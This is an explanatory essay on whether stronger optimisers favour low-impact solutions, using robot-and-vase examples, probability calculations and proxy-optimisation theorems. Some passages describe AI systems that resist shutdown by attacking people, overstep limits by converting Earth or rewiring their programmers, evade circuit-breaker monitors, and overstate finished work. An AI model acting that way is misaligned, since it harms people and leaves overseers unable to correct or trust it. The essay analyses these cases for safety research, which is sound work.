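# Do more capable optimisers favour low-impact, non-destructive solutions?

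## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A standard example in AI safety research is a robot that breaks a vase. Someone tells the robot to cross a room as quickly as it can. A vase stands directly between the robot and the far door, but the instruction doesn't mention it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the problem of side effects with a similar case, in which the robot has to move a box across the room. They expected a robot rewarded only for moving the box to knock the vase over.

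Some writers think a better robot would have gone round the vase. They argue that a system that is good at finding solutions finds ones that leave the surroundings intact, and that destruction is a sign of poor search. Others reply that a better robot is better at following its instruction, which specifies speed and doesn't mention the vase. Both sides apply the same reasoning to AI systems far more capable than people, which could do much more damage than breaking a vase. They are often arguing about different things, partly because "capable", "low-impact" and "complex" each have several meanings, and partly because the claim has at least four versions.

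### Search and its strength

An optimiser is a system that searches possible solutions or actions for those that score high on an objective. For the robot, the candidates are routes, and a shorter time is a better score. Search strength is how far up the ranking of possible outcomes the optimiser can reach. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring it by the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser reached, expressed in bits.

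$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all possible outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}$$

If the room allows 1,024 routes and the robot takes the fastest, it has reached one outcome in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes, an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits.

The formula fits the ordinary idea of search as trying many options. The best of N random candidates lands, on average, in the top 1/(N+1) of the ranking. A robot that compares about a thousand random routes therefore exerts roughly 10 bits of optimisation, and it must double the number of routes for each further bit. A clever method reaches the same rank with fewer tries. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for this kind of efficient optimisation.

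*How to measure optimisation power* points out that the number of bits depends on what counts as a random try. The same crossing gets a different count if it is compared with routes a blindfolded person might wander than if it is compared with routes a driver might plan. Rank also leaves out how easy the result was to get. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits for the same effort. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can compute exact values for most real problems. People who compare systems therefore use stand-ins such as computing power or test scores.

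Whose ranking is used matters most for this question. Ten bits towards a fast crossing is a position in a ranking by time, so the state of the vase does not affect it. Yudkowsky also remarks that optimising moves disorder from the variables an agent cares about to the ones it does not. Physics requires some disturbance elsewhere, but his example is a single photon of waste heat, so the remark does not show that optimisers must do damage such as breaking the vase.

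### Searching and acting

People use "optimiser" both for a program that solves a search problem and for an agent that pushes the world towards some state. *Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) shows that either can exist without the other. A linear program solver finds the best values for a set of numbers under given constraints, then stops. A simple reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from reward what to do in each situation, can steer its environment using a lookup table, without running any search.

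Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, describes the practical difference. A search process can build a candidate, score it and throw it away, and only the final output counts. A heat-seeking missile flies exactly one path, and every correction along the way has consequences. Chess programs combine the two, since they must play each move for real but choose it by exploring a great many imaginary ones. A robot that plans its route works the same way. It can drive through the vase a thousand times in its internal model at no cost to anybody, and the trail of damage begins with the first real movement. (A robot that learned by trial and error in the actual room would break actual vases while it learned.)

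The boundary between solvers and agents that act is not sharp. One reader of Skalse's article objected that every solver runs on a physical machine and so always affects its surroundings. Skalse answered by comparing a computer that solves linear programs with one that also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are clearly different, even if the harmless one is the better solver. Another reader asked about a powerful solver that finds plans for acting in the world but does not carry them out. Such a program breaks nothing by itself, though a person who follows its plan might. The claim about low-impact solutions therefore applies to agents that act and to plans that somebody carries out.

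Demski notes that a search program has an explicit list of possibilities, so one can compare its output with a random item on the list. An agent takes only one path, so one has to decide what would have happened otherwise to measure how much it changed, and therefore how much damage it did.

### Impact, side effects and complexity

Impact is how much the optimiser changes its environment, on a stated measure. The measure matters because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, a room with a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the measure represents it. A side effect is a change to the environment that the objective neither specifies nor scores. The robot's arrival at the door is an impact but not a side effect, and the broken vase is both.

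Side effects are not always bad, and Amodei and colleagues see no reason to avoid one that everyone likes. But they expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of an environment may reflect what people prefer, and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. "Damage" is a narrower term for side effects that someone has good reason to regret. The size of an impact does not determine how much damage it does. Repainting a room changes every wall without harming anything, whereas a scratch across a disk can destroy the only copy of an archive.

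Writers who expect capable systems to be gentle sometimes argue that an intelligent agent would understand a complex environment too well to destroy it. "Complexity" can refer to at least four different properties.

Variety is the number of different states or kinds of thing an environment contains. Organisation is the arrangement of parts so that they work together, as the walls of a vase hold water. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. Smashing a vase destroys its organisation but increases its Kolmogorov complexity, because the shards take longer to describe exactly. Similarly, a reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same water in liquid form. An agent that preserved Kolmogorov complexity could therefore still smash the vase or melt the ice.

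Information that is hard to recreate is closer to what most people want to protect. A factory-made vase can be replaced, but nobody can rerun the natural selection that produced a living species. Yudkowsky describes that process as the accumulation of complexity over billions of years. Morari's *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (2026), an essay that defends a strong version of the claim, relies on the related idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes, such as weather and evolution, is to let them run.

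The remaining meaning is the range of options that people and animals still have after the optimiser has acted. Amodei and colleagues discuss a related formal measure called empowerment, which is how precisely an agent's possible actions can determine its future state. An agent in a locked room has little empowerment, and it has more if it gets a key. The measure can miss the size of an effect, since a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit.

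### The paperclip maximiser and two theses

Much of the dispute involves the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which is capable enough to turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list in 2003. Many people took it as a warning about careless instructions, but according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, he has since said he meant a different failure, in which the designers give the system a goal other than paperclips but its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one. The entry also responds to the objection that such behaviour looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It argues that a human who did this would fail at nearly everything humans value, while the maximiser would be achieving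 its only goal.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents it as a claim about which designs are possible, not a prediction of which ones people will build.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, such as resources and self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal.

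### Four versions of the claim

The availability claim is that stronger search can find a less damaging solution at the same level of task success. Evidence for it would be a task, with a fixed standard of success, on which stronger search brings a less damaging plan within reach. Evidence against it would be tasks where extra search finds no such plan, for example because the vase fills the only doorway. The claim is modest because it concerns only what an optimiser could find, and an optimiser that looks only for speed may never examine the less damaging plans.

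The selection claim is that, with the same goal, stronger search tends to choose less damaging solutions. A test would hold the goal and environment fixed, increase only search strength, and measure the damage done by the chosen plans. The claim would be supported if damage fell across many kinds of task, and weakened if damage stayed level or rose. Because the claim describes a tendency, a single case is weak evidence for or against it. Finding that newer systems do less damage would not support the claim if their developers had also trained them to avoid damage, since the goal would then have changed along with the search.

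The diagnostic claim is that a destructive solution is evidence that the search behind it was weak. William Hertling, a novelist who writes about AI, leans towards this view. He expects the earliest AI problems to come from "a lack of relevant intelligence", though he adds that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. The claim holds only if weak searches produce destructive solutions more often than strong ones do. If weak robots break the vase in 40 per cent of runs and strong ones in 10 per cent, a broken vase makes the odds that the robot was weak four times higher. If both break it in 40 per cent of runs, a broken vase is no evidence about the robot's ability.

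The diagnostic claim must also rule out the possibility that the search was strong but the goal left out the vase. Yudkowsky notes that an observer who does not know what a mind prefers has to infer its preferences from the evidence before estimating its power, so the claim is only as reliable as that inference. It also requires a judgement of search strength that does not rest on the damage itself. Morari treats a failure to act on known dependence as insufficient intelligence, and gives the example of a smoker who knows the risks. Under that definition, some destructive acts count as unintelligent without any measurement.

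According to the goal-change claim, an agent comes to value preserving its surroundings as it becomes more capable. *The Superwisdom Thesis* defends a version of this, in which wisdom emerges naturally once a superintelligence is free of human constraints. Testing the claim requires cases where preservation takes the agent time or effort and brings it no benefit. A robot that spares the vase because shards would jam its wheels has kept its old goal and found a better route. A capable robot that took extra time to spare a vase that could never affect its crossing would support the claim, provided neither its instruction nor its training rewarded such care. An agent that is careful only when care benefits it is evidence against the claim. Morari's essay uses both ideas. It first derives concern for the environment from accurate self-interest, which requires no change of goal, and later concludes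 that enough understanding rules out indifference.

### The robot again

Suppose a weaker robot considers only two routes across the room, and a stronger one considers those and two more. Both aim to cross in the shortest time.

| Route | Time | Vase | Which robot considers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 14.0 s | intact | both |
| Slow straight line | 10.0 s | broken | both |
| Tight curve round the vase | 9.2 s | intact | stronger only |
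| Fast straight line | 9.0 s | broken | stronger only |

The weaker robot takes the slow straight line and breaks the vase. The stronger robot has a harmless route that is 0.8 seconds faster than the weaker robot's, so the availability claim is true in this room. But it takes the fast straight line to save another 0.2 seconds and also breaks the vase, so the selection claim is false. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". Stronger search can also make matters worse. If the weaker robot had not known about the straight line, it would have gone slowly along the wall and the vase would have survived.

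If the shards slow the wheels, any route through the vase takes half a second longer. The stronger robot's fast line through the vase now takes 9.5 seconds, so it chooses the tight curve instead. The weaker robot still drives through the vase, because that takes 10.5 seconds and its alternative takes 14. The robots and their goal are the same as before, but in this version of the room the better searcher avoids the vase, and a broken vase indicates that the weaker robot was driving.

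## The argument that destructive solutions are a sign of weak search

In a room where shards slow the wheels, the better searcher goes round the vase. Several writers think most of the world works like that room, so that an AI system clever enough to do great damage would also be clever enough to avoid it. They seldom set the argument out in steps, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

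1. A stronger optimiser considers every solution that a weaker one considers, and others as well.
2. Some of the added solutions reach the goal with less damage.
3. Damage is wasteful or costly.
4. Therefore a stronger optimiser will tend to avoid damage.

The conclusion is the selection claim. If it is true, weak optimisers cause a disproportionate share of the damage, and a destructive solution is evidence of weak search, which is the diagnostic claim.

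### Who makes the argument

Hertling gives the plainest informal version of the argument when he says that many threats from AI come from too little intelligence rather than too much. He repeats an example from a friend, the mathematician Chris Robson, that someone approached by a threatening stranger at night does not hope the stranger is unintelligent. Hertling also cites stock-trading programs, which he thinks could cause a global economic meltdown without understanding what they had done, and military drones that would kill on orders without making any judgement.

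The example of the stranger is weaker than it seems because it doesn't hold the goal fixed. A clever person usually has more to lose from a street robbery, and clever and stupid strangers may want different things. Hertling himself mentions a novel that makes the opposite case, Warwick Collins's *Computer One*, in which a machine clever enough to see that people could turn it off has a reason to attack them first.

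Loosemore (2014) gives a much fuller version of this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He mainly criticises a scenario in which an AI system told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He also quotes an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined a system trained to recognise smiling faces that ends up filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that such a system would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

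Loosemore also argues that a superintelligent system would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short. So if its programmers protested about the drip, it would have good grounds to suspect its own reasoning. Loosemore thinks that carrying on regardless would contradict what the system knows about itself. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take far more context into account.

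This depends on what the system is supposed to be mistaken about. If its objective is to maximise pleasure, the protest is excellent evidence of what the programmers wanted, but it doesn't show that the drip produces less pleasure. The system can conclude that its designers made a mistake and still rank the drip first.

Loosemore's answer is to add a part of the program that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had argued, in reply to a similar idea, that a system built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do that before consulting them. The question is a good one if the system cannot act until a plan has passed the check. But if the programmers' satisfaction is one more quantity to maximise, rewiring scores very well, and a stronger search is more likely to find it. The two systems differ in design, and either could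 have a search of any strength.

Another argument for this conclusion depends on how "intelligence" is defined. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* argues that a general intelligence must be able to doubt its own goals and reason about ethics, so a paperclip maximiser could only be a set of narrow tools. One reader replied that an AI system that wants things that are bad for humans "is not making an intellectual mistake". The opposing view can also depend on a definition. According to an essay in Quanta Magazine, the paperclip story follows if one defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and assumes that people can give a system any goal and that it would do anything to achieve it. Neither definition settles whether a system that searches better for ways to achieve the same goal would do less damage.

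### What a longer list of candidates guarantees

Call the weaker optimiser's candidates A and the stronger one's B. The first premise is that B contains everything in A. If S(x) is how well a candidate x does the task and D(x) is the damage it causes, then for any required level of success s that A can reach:

$$\min_{x \in B,\ S(x) \ge s} D(x) \ \le \ \min_{x \in A,\ S(x) \ge s} D(x)$$

The stronger optimiser's least damaging candidate is never more damaging than the weaker one's, because adding candidates cannot raise the minimum damage among them. This holds in every environment and on every measure of damage. Together with the second premise, that some of the new candidates are less damaging, it implies the availability claim.

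But an optimiser picks the candidate that scores highest on its objective, which may not be the one that does the least damage. A longer list of candidates guarantees only that the winning score will be at least as high as before. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes planning as a search for the best strategy among a vast number of possibilities, in which more resources give better solutions. "Better" here means scoring higher on the objective, so a better solution can still break the vase if the objective leaves it out.

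*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an extreme example, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that keeps resetting time until events match a specified goal. The device has a regret button and gives a hugely negative value to any future in which the user presses it. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them first. That future scores very well because nobody pressed the button. The device had access to many futures in which the user lived and was content, but that access did not make it choose one.

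The first premise is also an idealisation. Good search programs save computation by discarding whole groups of candidates without examining them, so a strong program may never evaluate a route that a weak one finds. If it discards slow routes early, it may discard non-destructive ones with them. Its list then no longer includes everything on the weaker program's list, and even the guarantee about minimum damage fails.

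The third premise, that damage is wasteful or costly, doesn't specify for whom. A broken vase is a loss to its owner but may be no loss to the robot. Damage can even help an optimiser achieve its goal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out an argument that a badly specified goal, without further constraints, gives a system reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything there for resources. On this argument, the optimiser would be wasting resources by leaving those things intact.

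### Three paths and three objectives

A second room has two vases and three useful paths. Both robots know a 10-step path that breaks one vase and a 12-step detour that breaks none. Only the stronger robot finds an 8-step path that breaks both.

| Objective | Weaker robot | Stronger robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | 10 steps, breaks 1 | 8 steps, breaks 2 |
| Arrive within 12 steps | either path, breaks 0.5 on average | any path, breaks 1 on average |
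| Fewest steps, each vase costs 3 | 12 steps, breaks 0 | 12 steps, breaks 0 |

When the objective is the fewest steps, the robot with stronger search does twice as much damage. Both robots find the harmless detour, but neither chooses it because it takes 12 steps and their destructive routes take 10 and 8.

Every path fully meets the objective "arrive within 12 steps", so the objective doesn't favour any of them. The averages in the table assume that each robot picks at random among the acceptable paths it knows. The weaker robot then breaks a vase half the time, while the stronger one is equally likely to break none, one or two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an agent in practice needs only a plan that is good enough. The stronger robot now breaks one vase on average instead of two, as one might expect when it no longer insists on the fastest path, but it still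 does more harm than the weaker robot. If a designer told both robots to settle ties in favour of intact vases, both would take the detour, because the objective would then include the vases.

With a penalty of 3 per vase, the detour scores 12, the 10-step path scores 13 and the 8-step path scores 14, so both robots take the detour. At a penalty of exactly 2, all three paths score 12. Both robots leave the vases alone whenever the penalty is above 2, but below 2 the weaker robot breaks one and the stronger robot breaks two. In this room, the penalty determines whether a robot breaks anything, and search strength matters only when the penalty is below 2.

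With different paths, the stronger robot could do better than the weaker one, as it did in the room where shards slowed the wheels. Estimating how often each kind of room occurs would take a statistical model. But a small change to this room shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose the weaker robot had never found the detour, so that the stronger robot's extra paths include a gentler one, as the second premise requires. If both robots choose paths only by the number of steps, the weaker robot still breaks one vase and the stronger robot two, although every broken vase costs its owner money. In a building full of such rooms, all three premises would be true and stronger search would regularly do more damage.

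### What a broken vase is evidence of

The claim that destructive solutions are a sign of weak search could still be a useful rule of thumb, even if the argument for it fails. It is an inference from an effect (a destructive solution) to a cause (weak search), so we can test it with probabilities. The figures below are invented for illustration.

An observer finds a broken vase and knows that a robot did it. Half the robots in the building are weak searchers and half are strong. Weak robots break a vase in 60 per cent of runs, whatever their objective, because they find few alternatives. Suppose first that every robot's objective charges heavily for vases. Strong robots then find a way round, and break one in only 10 per cent of runs. By Bayes' rule:

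$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{broken}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

The observer's confidence that the robot was weak rises from 50 to 86 per cent, as the diagnostic claim predicts.

Now suppose the objective rewards only speed, and that driving through a vase usually saves time. Strong robots find these short cuts and break a vase in 90 per cent of runs. The same calculation now puts the chance that a robot that broke a vase is weak at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45), or 40 per cent. The broken vase is now evidence that the robot was strong, because breaking it saves time, which the objective rewards.

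The observer usually doesn't know the objective. If the two objectives are equally likely, and strong and weak robots are equally likely to have either, a strong robot breaks a vase in 50 per cent of runs overall. Seeing a broken vase then raises the probability that the robot was weak only from 50 to about 55 per cent, but raises the probability that its objective ignored vases from 50 to 68 per cent. So in this example, a broken vase is better evidence about the robot's goal than about its ability.

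*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes the same ambiguity in a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera shows. Or it may have learned the wrong goal. If the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not, it may have learned to shoot people in hats. A single death is consistent with either explanation. Better aim would fix a drone that aims badly, but it would make a drone with the wrong goal more deadly.

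More observations could separate the two explanations. A drone that cannot aim should miss in all directions, whereas one with the wrong goal should reliably hit people in hats and not soldiers without them. Similarly, if the robot broke vases only where that saved time, it was probably searching well for a fast solution. If it was slow and also broke vases, its search was weak, but the slowness alone would have shown that.

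Some evidence from current AI systems appears to support the claim that destructive solutions are a sign of weak search. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that these systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. Weak search would produce that pattern, since difficult tasks stretch a system's abilities. But the same faults are also common on tasks that a program cannot easily check, where training may reward work that merely looks finished and so give the system a faulty goal. Since many difficult tasks are also hard to check, the pattern is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

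*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a hypothetical superintelligent theorem prover that might turn the Earth into computing hardware, because every extra unit of time, security or computing power makes it slightly more likely to settle its conjecture. A weak prover with the same goal could not do this. A planet converted in this way would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a powerful optimiser, and would give no reason to think that the optimiser had overlooked a less destructive way to settle the conjecture.

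### When the optimiser pays for the damage

The argument works much better when the optimiser itself bears the cost. Suppose it maximises task success minus a charge c for each unit of damage:

$$\text{score}(x) = S(x) - c\,D(x), \qquad c > 0$$

If two plans do the task equally well, the less damaging one scores higher. An optimiser that chose the more damaging plan must have missed the other one, so in this case destruction is a sign of weak search. In the room with two vases and a charge of 3, suppose again that the weaker robot had never found the detour. It would take the 10-step path and break a vase, for a total of 13, while the stronger robot would take the detour, for a total of 12.

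A penalty for breaking vases does not rule out breaking them when the robot gains more than it loses, though. If still stronger search found a 5-step path through both vases, that path would score 11, from 5 steps plus a penalty of 6, and would beat the detour. At most, then, destruction is a sign of weak search when the optimiser loses more from it than it gains.

*Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* offers some support for this argument. It models an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate designs by varying them and keeping the better ones. In this model, any design that scores below a threshold when tested is lost for good, and the population shrinks by one, as it might if each candidate were a physical robot. The search did best when it was cautious, with settings that limited randomness, such as preserving the best designs and using gentler mutations.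 However, the only losses it had to avoid were those in its own population.

Even an optimiser that searches thoroughly may destroy things because it doesn't know enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents whose performance must eventually approach the best possible in any computable environment. Such an agent can't give up on an action after a finite number of tries, because in some computable environment one more try would bring maximum reward for ever. The paper proves that, unless the true environment offers permanent maximum reward, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or cease to be regularly accessible to the agent. The event could be the agent's own destruction. These agents meet a far higher standard than any practical system, and they run dangerous experiments because the standard requires it, so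 the resulting damage is not a sign of weak search.

Other people's reactions can also be hard to foresee. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system that optimises on its own among adapting agents undermines itself, because its arrival changes their behaviour and invalidates what it learned in training. Damage that provokes retaliation would then harm the optimiser greatly. But the paper argues that the difficulty is structural and that scale is unlikely to remove it. If that is right, a very capable system could do damage that later harms it, even if it searched well among the outcomes it could predict.

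The most practical way to penalise a misbehaving system is to switch it off. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, so systems that read instructions too literally would fail early. They also expect agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

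This kind of filter could make surviving systems less destructive, but it works by replacing or redesigning the ones that fail, so it doesn't show that a given robot would have spared the shop if it had searched harder. The filter also requires people to test systems before trusting them. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) disputes that they do. It describes people giving AI systems access to inboxes, bank accounts and physical infrastructure, with no agreed way to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did.

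### Harm from simple systems

Hertling's examples do show that a system can be harmful without being clever. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* blames "mindless algorithms" for the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, adds the simple experiments in which companies show users different versions of a page and keep whichever earns more clicks. DialecticEel estimates a company's total effect on a person as roughly the intensity of the interaction multiplied by its length. A crude program that someone uses for hours every day can therefore have a large effect, particularly if people compete to supply the content it promotes.

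None of this gives a harm rate for strong systems, and the diagnostic claim needs the rates for both weak and strong ones. In the vase calculation, the weak robots broke a vase in 60 per cent of runs throughout, but the conclusion changed from "probably weak" to "probably strong" when the rate for strong robots went from 10 to 90 per cent. A catalogue of accidents caused by simple programs supplies only the rate for weak systems.

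Some people who discuss these accidents doubt that more capable systems would be safer. One reader of DialecticEel's article agreed that video recommendations already do harm, and thought they would do far more if the recommender were much smarter than its viewers and could anticipate what they might do next. Brookings similarly argues that circuit breakers, which detect abnormal patterns in a market, can catch a mindless trading program, but that a more capable agent pursuing a harmful objective might learn to avoid triggering them. Both are predictions, but they address a case missing from Hertling's examples, in which the search is strong and the goal is still harmful.

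## When stronger search lowers damage and when it raises it

In the rooms with vases, stronger search made the robot do less damage in some rooms and more in others, depending on the routes each room contained. A small statistical model shows how the average damage over many rooms changes as the optimiser considers more candidates.

### An optimiser that ignores damage

Suppose an optimiser compares n candidate plans, each with a task score U and an amount of damage D. Across all plans, U and D each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). A plan picked at random has an average damage of 0, and a plan with a damage of 1 does more damage than about 84 per cent of plans.

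The correlation r between a plan's score and its damage is positive if high-scoring plans tend to do more damage, as when the fastest route runs through a vase. It is negative if they tend to do less, as when shards from a broken vase slow the wheels. If r is 0, a plan's score gives no information about its damage.

The optimiser picks the plan with the highest U. Let m(n) be the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Plans with a score of U do an average damage of rU, so:

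$$E[D \text{ of the chosen plan}] = r \cdot m(n)$$

| Correlation | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r = −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.75 | −0.97 |

For this optimiser, the selection claim is true only if r is negative, and the three premises for the claim do not imply that r is negative.

The effect of search grows slowly with the number of candidates. At r = 0.3, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the average damage from 0.97 to 1.46, because m(n) is about 4.86 for a million candidates. With r = 0.3 and 1,000 candidates, about 16 per cent of the chosen plans do less damage than the average random plan, so a single low-damage result is weak evidence about r.

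### A small weight on damage

Now suppose the optimiser cares a little about damage and picks the plan with the highest U − wD, where w is the weight it puts on damage. This combined score has a variance of 1 + w² − 2wr, and its covariance with damage is r − w. The average damage of the chosen plan becomes:

$$E[D] = \frac{r - w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 - 2wr}} \cdot m(n)$$

Search strength affects damage only through m(n), which is positive and grows with n. More search therefore magnifies the effect of r − w without changing its direction. A stronger optimiser does less damage if w is greater than r, and more if w is smaller.

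With r = 0 and 1,000 candidates, raising w from 0 to 0.1 lowers average damage from 0 to about −0.32, while the average task score drops from 3.24 to 3.23, a loss of about 0.5 per cent. With only 10 candidates, the same weight lowers damage by 0.15. The claim that capable optimisers favour low-impact solutions is therefore partly right, because an optimiser with even a slight preference against damage can avoid a good deal of it with little loss of task score, and it avoids more as its search improves. Near the top of a long list, several plans are nearly tied on task score, so a small weight is enough to decide between them. The optimiser with w = 0.1 and 1,000 candidates also does better on both measures than one with w = 0 and 100 candidates, which scores 2.51 and does average damage.

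Care costs more when damage and success go together. The next table uses r = 0.3.

| Weight on damage | Damage, 10 candidates | Damage, 1,000 candidates | Task score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.32 | −0.67 | 12.8% |

With a weight of 0.1, which was enough at r = 0, the optimiser now does more damage as it gets stronger. Its designers might miss this in early tests, because the damage at 10 candidates is less than half the damage at 1,000.

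### Variables that the objective omits

A weight on damage protects only what the objective counts as damage. If a robot is penalised for damaging vases but not carpets, its w for carpets is zero.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses a general point that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in a comment on the website Edge.org. If an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others. A robot rewarded only for speed, for example, will make its motor noisier to save even a hundredth of a second, and will continue until the motor can give no more speed.

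Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and people are better off when any of them rises. A robot's objective is only a proxy for what its designers want, and it rises with only some of these attributes. The attributes all compete for shared resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also cannot fall below a minimum value.

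Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have finished.

Their example is a content recommendation system. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

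For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and no value can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four values are 5, which gives 20. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. This reduces the total to about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

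Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall, and researchers have measured it in trained systems. In the example, the omitted attributes fall from the first step, well before the total does, so someone who watched only the total would at first conclude that more optimisation was better for everyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. It gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, whatever search method the robot uses. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. (In the formal version, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.)

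The theorem depends heavily on these assumptions. If an attribute omitted from the proxy shares no resources with those included, the robot gains nothing by lowering it. The colour of the walls, for instance, has no effect on how fast a robot can cross a room. The theorem also assumes that increasing the included attributes always raises the proxy's value, and that the robot raises that value as far as it can. Instrumental convergence makes the assumption of shared resources more plausible for very capable systems, which could use almost any matter or energy, but the theorem does not show how capable a system would have to be to do so.

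Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an "efficient" robot, which is close to what defenders of gentle optimisers have in mind. It rejects a state if it could score at least as well on its proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. Without this assumption, a robot might greatly reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in score, and switching it off at once gives its owners the best guarantee they can get. With an efficient robot, gains on the proxy near the starting state are real gains if the proxy contains the attributes people currently care about most. Further away, people have to revise the proxy or stop the robot. Efficiency therefore prevents pointless damage, but the robot still does any damage that raises its score.

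If the robot had to hold constant every attribute omitted from the proxy, each gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain, however far the robot moved from the starting state. Impact penalties are meant to achieve something like this, but the designers don't have a list of the attributes they left out.

A proxy can also go wrong by giving something too much weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can earn a large reward, M, at its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 at a stepping stone on the way. If M is 100 and each round trip takes a thousand steps, for example, pursuing the final goal earns 0.1 per step, whereas staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays there for ever, and an optimiser too weak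 to find that policy would serve its designers better.

### How rare extreme plans are

In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly, which is why damage in the correlation model grew so slowly. Other distributions, such as those of financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value rises.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat a candidate's proxy score as its true value plus an error. Uncounted damage is one source of error, because a proxy that leaves out some of a plan's damage overrates the plan by that amount. They then examine how the average true value of candidates with proxy scores above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

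If the error is independent of the true value and large errors become rare fast enough, stronger selection raises the average true value of the selected candidates without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. But if the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of a random candidate as selection gets stronger, because the higher scores come from larger errors.

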